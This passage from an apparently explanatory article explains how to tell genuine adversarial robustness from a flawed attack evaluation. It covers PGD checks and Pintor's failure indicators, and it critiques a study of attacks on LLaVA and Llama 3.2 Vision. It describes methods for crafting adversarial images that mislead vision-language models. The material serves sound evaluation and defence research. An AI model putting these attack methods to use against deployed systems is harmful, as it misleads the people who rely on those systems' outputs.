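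| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 (2021) | 8/255 | 88.74% | 66.10% | 22.6 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 (2020) | 8/255 | 91.10% | 65.87% | 25.2 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 (2023) | 8/255 | 93.69% | 63.89% | 29.8 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-S | 4/255 | 75.0% | 53.6% | 21.4 |
| ImageNet, Swin-B | 4/255 | 79.1% | 53.1% | 26.0 |

Progress has been substantial but gradual. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues lost 43 points of accuracy under AutoAttack, about twice as much as the current leader loses. *VanillaBench* counts 98 CIFAR-10 networks published between 2018 and 2024 on the ranking at this budget.

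Suppose a new CIFAR-10 model has 90% clean accuracy and loses only two points to PGD at 8/255. If the result were real, its robust accuracy would be 88%, about 14 points higher than the leader's. That single gain would equal nearly half of the improvement made since Mądry and colleagues' network. A fault in the attack is the more likely explanation, as it was for many of the re-tested defences.

Accuracy drops should be compared on the same data, with the same perturbation budget and similar clean accuracy. The 1.5-point drop that Tjeng and colleagues confirmed was on MNIST, an easier dataset. They also verified a CIFAR-10 network at 8/255. Its accuracy fell by 3.6 points under PGD, while the true drop is between 4.4 and 4.7 points. That is far smaller than the leader's drop, but the network classifies only 27% of clean images correctly.

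## Which checks tell a robust model from a weak attack?

For most large networks, no verifier can prove robustness in a reasonable time, so a tester has to judge a small accuracy drop by checking the attack itself. Many of the usual checks come from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues. Most of these checks compare two results that should come out in a known order if the attack works properly. The wrong order is evidence that the attack missed adversarial examples, though an attack can pass these checks and still miss some.

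### Raising the budget

A larger ε-ball contains every image in a smaller one, so attacked accuracy on the same inputs should never rise as ε grows. If it rises from 33% to 37% on 500 images, and the model's output isn't random, the attack missed adversarial examples for at least 20 of those images at the larger ε.

Accuracy that barely falls as the attack budget grows is suspicious too. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that answers questions about pictures. On VQA v2, a general question set, doubling Auto-PGD's budget from 4/255 to 8/255 lowered accuracy only from 28.40% to 26.34%. On TextVQA, which asks about writing in pictures, accuracy rose from 6.2% to 6.52%. A stronger sequence of attacks reduced accuracy to 0% on both sets at 8/255.

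A steadily falling accuracy curve is weaker evidence, because an attack can miss adversarial examples at every budget and still find more of them as the budget grows.

At very large budgets, the tester knows that adversarial examples exist. With a budget of 128/255, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey. The model must then give the same answer for every image, so its accuracy on ten equally common classes can be at most 10%. With a budget of 255/255, the attacker can replace a cat with a truck, so accuracy should fall to zero unless the model gives the same answer for every possible input. If accuracy stays well above these levels, the attack has failed to find adversarial examples that exist.

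That failure doesn't prove that the result at 8/255 is wrong, since one of the ballot networks was just as accurate at that budget under an attack that worked. Passing the check is even less conclusive, because it is much easier to find an image that the network classifies as a truck when the attack can change every pixel by any amount.

### Comparing PGD with other attacks

PGD should do at least as much damage as FGSM, because it searches the same box more thoroughly. When it does less, as on the network-traffic data, its steps may be too short or its gradients may be misleading. But beating FGSM is weak evidence that an attack is strong, because a ten-step attack can do so and still miss most of what a longer attack would find.

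An even easier test for PGD is to beat random noise. The tester draws many random points from the ε-ball around each image and counts the image as broken if any of them fools the model. If PGD does no better with the same number of tries, its gradients are probably useless, as they were for the Hyperprior compression defence. Beating random noise shows little, because ordinary networks tolerate so much of it that even a poor attack will usually do better.

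A more demanding check is to compare PGD with a black-box attack, which uses only the model's outputs. An attacker with complete access to the model can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if the black-box attack leaves a lower accuracy, something is wrong with PGD, and masked gradients are a likely cause. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) reports that RobustBench now flags a model when Square Attack lowers its accuracy more than the gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack do. The paper warns that the flag won't catch every flawed evaluation, because adversarial examples are harder to find with black-box attacks.

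Another check is to compare a direct attack with a transfer attack, which uses images designed to fool a different model. The direct attack should do more damage. *Robust CLIP* (2024) took images designed to fool OpenFlamingo and tested them on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has a different language model. At 4/255, these images lowered LLaVA's captioning score from 115.5 to 25.5, while a direct attack lowered it to 3.1. If the direct attack had left a score of 60, the transfer result would have shown that it was too weak, even before anyone found what was wrong with the gradients.

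### Searching harder

The tester should also repeat the attack with more steps, more restarts and different losses until accuracy stops falling. In *AERIAL*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) compared step counts in a pilot test on EEGNet, a small network that predicts which of four movements a person is imagining from the brain's electrical signals. With a budget of 0.005 on standardised signals, accuracy was 37.36% whether PGD ran for 10, 20 or 50 steps.

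The main test used 20 steps of ε/4 with five random restarts, which is enough to cross the whole box several times. Accuracy fell from 57.39% to 22.83%. PGD was at least as strong as FGSM at all four budgets tested. Adversarial examples made on two lower-precision versions of the network left accuracy at about 22.9%, so transfer attacks weren't stronger than the direct attack either.

The step-count check was fairly easy to pass here. FGSM takes only one step, and its results were within one percentage point of PGD's at every budget, so 50 steps couldn't add much. The check also can't detect masked gradients, because extra steps don't fix them. In the EEG study, the better evidence that the gradients worked is that accuracy fell below the 25% expected from guessing.

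Rehman and Shafique also found a small drop that did not indicate robustness. After they removed 70% of EEGNet's weights to make it smaller, its accuracy was 25.96% on clean signals and 24.01% under PGD. They took this two-point drop as a sign that the compression had ruined the network, since its accuracy on clean signals was already barely better than guessing.

Changing the loss can matter more than adding steps, and no single loss is best for every model. Croce and Hein found DLR more dependable than cross-entropy overall, but Pintor and colleagues found that cross-entropy worked better against two defences designed to detect and reject adversarial inputs. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced their accuracies to 3% and 2%, while the same attack with DLR left them at 68% and 20%. The second model gave nearly equal scores to all classes on unusual inputs, so the denominator of the DLR loss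 became extremely small and the attack stalled.

A related check is to rescale the logits, as Croce and Hein did, and rerun the attack. If accuracy under attack changes a lot, the lowest accuracy is the one to report.

### Watching a single attack

Repeated runs take a lot of computation, so it would help if the course of a single run showed whether a model was robust. Durgule investigated this with three copies of a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. One copy was trained only on clean images, and the other two on a mixture of clean images and PGD examples, with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. The table shows their accuracy under 20 steps of PGD with three restarts.

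| Training | Clean | Attacked at 0.1 | Attacked at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD examples at 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| PGD examples at 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Durgule then ran PGD once on each of 3,000 images that each network had classified correctly, recording the loss, the model's prediction and the similarity between successive gradients at every step. The two adversarially trained networks had similar average final losses, 0.388 and 0.440, although their accuracies at a budget of 0.2 differ by nearly 60 points. Durgule concludes that smooth loss curves and steady gradients don't reliably indicate how robust a model is.

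The conclusion is sensible, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. The loss curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, where the two networks' accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so similar curves are to be expected. The experiment does show that a loss curve recorded at one budget doesn't indicate whether accuracy will collapse at a larger one.

The two networks' gradient patterns differed, although the abstract also describes them as similar. At the first step, the average similarity between successive gradients was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2, where 1 means that the direction didn't change and 0 means that the two directions were unrelated. The network trained at 0.2 was more robust, even though its gradients were less consistent. A tester therefore shouldn't take erratic gradients as proof of masking, or steady ones as proof of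 robustness.

The number of steps before the first wrong answer separated the three networks best. The undefended network usually failed after one step, while the network trained at 0.2 still classified many images correctly through all 20. But the share of images that last all 20 steps is just the accuracy under a single attack run, so this measure isn't independent evidence of robustness. A high share could also mean that the attack was weak.

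### Tests with a known answer

Another way to check an attack is to run it on a model already known to be weak. The simplest choice is a model with the same architecture and training data as the defended one, but no defence. PGD at the usual perturbation budget should reduce its accuracy to almost zero. If it doesn't, the tester should look for a mistake in the units, the labels or the code before drawing any conclusion about the defended model.

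If the twin's accuracy collapses, the attack works on ordinary gradients. It may still fail on the defended model, because the defence may make the gradients useless. The test by Zimmermann and colleagues checks for this by planting known adversarial examples in the defended model itself. An attack that misses them shouldn't be trusted on the original model. Even an attack that finds them may miss others that are harder to find.

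Both tests take little work compared with inventing a new attack. They also help when every attack the tester has tried gives the same small drop, which makes the other checks hard to interpret. The results might match because the model is robust or because all the attacks have the same fault. A test with a known weakness can distinguish between these explanations.

### Six indicators of attack failure

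Pintor and colleagues argue that the 2019 guidelines are difficult to apply, so researchers have mostly neglected them. So they turned common faults into six measurements that a program can make while the attack runs.

| Indicator | Warning sign | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Use a smooth approximation of the faulty part |
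| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by at least 10% on average at random points very close to the image | Average the loss over many random draws |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later point that isn't one | Return the best point found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The best loss was still improving noticeably in the last ten steps | Use more steps or longer ones |
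| Transfer failure | The example fools a substitute model but not the real one | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Change the loss |

The third fault, which is easy to overlook, is checking only the final image. PGD can cross into a wrong class at step 12 and return to the right one by step 20. A program with this fault records a failed attack, although the attack had succeeded at step 12. Pintor and colleagues found this flaw in the PGD code of Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, four popular libraries. In the original evaluation of k-Winners-Take-All, the attack found an adversarial example and then discarded it on 23% of the images.

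The tester should check the first two indicators before running the full attack, because they need only about ten images and either of the faults they detect can make the attack pointless. The next three use the results of the finished attack. If none of them shows a problem but the attack still fails, the tester removes the perturbation budget and tries again.

Pintor and colleagues tested the indicators on seven defences, using 100 images for each. At least one indicator gave a warning for each defence's original evaluation. After they applied the remedies, accuracies that had ranged from 32% to 95% fell to between 0% and 9%. The largest fall, from 95% to 1%, was for defensive distillation, a training method that makes a network extremely confident. The attack worked once it used the logits instead of the probabilities. No indicator gave a warning for either of two networks with sound evaluations,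 one undefended and one adversarially trained.

These results show that the indicators can catch known mistakes, but not how often they raise false alarms. The researchers chose most of the seven defences because earlier re-tests had already broken them, and two sound evaluations are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. When they tried six more robust models, the last indicator gave a warning for all six, on 2 to 10 of 10 images per model. They call those evaluations unreliable, which may be too strong. An attack can get stuck far outside the budget and still find most of the adversarial examples within it, and stronger attacks on similar networks from RobustBench have usually lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point.

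Pintor and colleagues note that a more powerful attack might still succeed even if no indicator gives a warning, just as software that passes its tests may still have bugs.

### Two vision-language models

*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) reports small accuracy drops that fail several of these checks. The researchers attacked two models that answer questions about pictures. LLaVA-1.5-13B connects an image encoder called CLIP to a language model through a simple projection layer. Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision feeds image information to its language model through more complex cross-attention layers. Neither model was trained to resist adversarial examples. They used 500 questions from VQA v2, and PGD could change the picture but not the question.

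| Budget | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 4/255 | about 80% | 32.4% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

Clean accuracy for the last Llama result was 41.6% because the run was interrupted and restarted on a different sample. Llama's largest drop was 10.4 points, compared with 36.0 for LLaVA. Fox and colleagues therefore suggest that Llama is more robust, possibly because of its cross-attention layers, larger image encoder and much larger training set.

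Llama's results fail the first check, because its attacked accuracy rises from 33.0% at 8/255 to 37.4% at 128/255. The researchers write that each run drew its own sample, and they put the sampling error at 3 to 4 points. With separate random samples, the margin of error on the difference would be about 6 points, and the rise could be chance. But clean accuracy was exactly 42.8% in five of the six runs, which suggests that those five used the same questions. In that case, sampling error can't explain the rise, and the attack missed adversarial examples for at least 22 questions at 128/255, since it could have reused its images from 8/255.

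LLaVA passes that check but fails the next one. With a budget of 128/255, the attacker could have made every picture plain grey, but LLaVA answered 67.4% of the questions correctly. It answered 51.4% correctly when every pixel could take any value.

It's harder to say how low accuracy should have fallen here than in a test with ten classes, because a language model can often guess the colour of grass or the number of wheels on a bicycle without looking at the picture. Asking the same 500 questions with a grey image would measure this, but Fox and colleagues don't report that baseline. Even if LLaVA could answer half the questions that way, a working attack should push accuracy below half, because the attacker knows the right answer and can choose a picture that points to a wrong one.

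A grey-image test would also help explain Llama's results. Meta reported 75.2% accuracy for the model on VQA v2, far above the 42.8% in this study, and Fox and colleagues suspect that their prompts, image processing or generation settings caused the gap. If any of these made Llama answer mostly from the question, changing the image would have little effect at any attack budget, and accuracy would stay within a narrow range, as it does in the table. This is only a conjecture, but testing it would take just 500 more answers and no attack.

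#### Evidence from a smaller LLaVA

The best reason to doubt the LLaVA result comes from attacks on a smaller version of the model. In *Robust CLIP*, the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B on VQA v2 fell from 74.5% to 2.9% at 2/255 and 0.0% at 4/255. The two versions use the same kind of image encoder and differ mainly in the size of the language model. Fox and colleagues cite earlier work in which a larger language model did not make such systems more robust. The larger version is therefore very unlikely to be truly about 80% accurate at a budget where the smaller one's accuracy is 0%.

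The 7B model would also have made a good control. If the same code had left it with 80% accuracy at 4/255, the researchers would have known that the attack was at fault.

#### What probably weakened the attack

The number of steps can't be the whole explanation. Fox and colleagues took 5 steps of about 0.002 at the smallest budget and 30 steps of about 0.063 at the largest. The steps total 1.25 and 1.88 times the budget, so in both cases the attack could get from the original image to the edge of the allowed region. Still, the attack was short compared with the one in *Robust CLIP*, which used 100 steps for each of several correct answers. For the harder goal of making LLaVA write one exact sentence, *Robust CLIP*'s attack at 2/255 succeeded 59.3% of the time with 500 steps and every time with 10,000.

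Half precision may have weakened the attack by Fox and colleagues, because it rounds small gradients to zero sooner. But Malik and colleagues also used half precision in their simpler attack on the 7B model, and it still lowered accuracy by 49 percentage points at 8/255. The attack by Fox and colleagues lowered the 13B model's accuracy by 8.4 points. Rounding alone probably doesn't explain most of the difference.

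The loss is a more likely explanation for the small accuracy drop. Fox and colleagues say they maximised the model's "internal loss function", and their formula for the attack includes the picture and the question but not the correct answer. An attack needs the correct answer to push the model away from it. If the loss measured something like how well the model predicts the words of the question, PGD could raise it a great deal without changing the answer. It is unclear from the published description which loss the code used.

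Even a loss based on one correct answer can be too narrow, because an attack that makes "sofa" less likely may lead the model to write "couch", which is also right. *Robust CLIP* therefore attacked the five most common human answers to each question in turn, then tried to force the replies "Maybe" and "Word". In Malik and colleagues' study, the attack that left 26.34% accuracy used one correct answer. The attack that left 0% used several, and was repeated in single precision on the questions the model still answered correctly. Because both settings changed together, we can't tell how much each contributed.

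A separate test suggests that higher precision alone isn't enough for a strong attack. *Robust CLIP* attacked OpenFlamingo, fitted with a more robust image encoder, using perturbations of up to 2/255. An older attack run entirely in single precision left 38.0% accuracy on VQA v2. The new attack sequence, run mostly in half precision, left 26.3% and took about an eighth of the time.

#### Lenient scoring

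The scoring may also have counted some successful attacks as failures. The usual VQA score gives full credit only when at least three of ten human annotators gave the same answer. Fox and colleagues accepted any answer that matched a single annotator's answer, contained it, or was contained in it. Taken literally, this rule would mark "I don't know" as correct whenever an annotator wrote "no", because "know" contains "no".

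This would raise both clean and attacked accuracy. *Robust CLIP* reports 75.5% clean accuracy for the same LLaVA model, about 12 points lower than in this study. But the effect could be larger under attack, because an attacked model may write a long, rambling reply that happens to contain the right word.

#### The architectural explanation

The attack has so many likely faults that we can't yet say the two models differ in robustness, let alone that architecture is the reason. The models also differ in their training data, image encoders and language models, so even with a sound attack, two results couldn't show which difference mattered.

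The models' ranking depends on the measure. At 8/255, Llama lost 9.8 of its 42.8 points, or 23% of its accuracy, while LLaVA lost 8.4 of its 87.4 points, or 10%. By percentage lost, Llama is the more fragile model at every budget up to 16/255, and the order reverses only at the two largest budgets. Fox and colleagues establish that changing the picture can make both models less accurate. The drops they measured are lower limits on the damage an attacker could do, which is probably much greater.

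### What a report has to state

In November 2026, NIST released a public draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, with comments open until 18 December. It defines common terms for attacks and defences, with a focus on AI agents, and is meant to inform future standards and practice guides. Common terms would help in a field where "robust accuracy" has two meanings, but judging a small drop also requires the details of the attack. A report should state:

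- **The budget:** the value of ε, the distance measure and the units, including whether the limit applies before or after standardisation.
- **The search:** the step size, number of steps, starting point and number of restarts at every budget. Fox and colleagues give the step size and number of steps for only two of their six budgets.
- **The loss:** its formula, the label or answer it uses and the numerical precision of the calculation.
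- **The code:** the library and version, any changed defaults, and whether the attack returns its best point or its last one.
- **The defence:** how the attack handles random parts of the model and parts without useful gradients.
- **The inputs:** how many there were, how the testers chose them and whether they used the same ones at every budget.
- **The scoring:** clean accuracy on those same inputs, the rule for a correct answer and the score that the model gets from a blank input.
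- **The checks:** accuracy over a range of budgets, and the results with more steps, more restarts, another loss and at least one attack that doesn't use gradients.

Rehman and Shafique report much of this in a few sentences. They give their budgets, step size, number of steps and restarts, and explain that the limits apply to standardised signals. A reader can work out from those numbers that the attack could cross the whole box of allowed perturbations.

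Testers should also publish the model's weights and the adversarial examples. The examples let others confirm that each change stays within the budget, a check that would have exposed the error in the first re-test of *Ensemble everything everywhere*. The weights matter more for a claim of robustness, because the dispute is over inputs on which the attack failed, and other researchers can test those only by attacking the model themselves.
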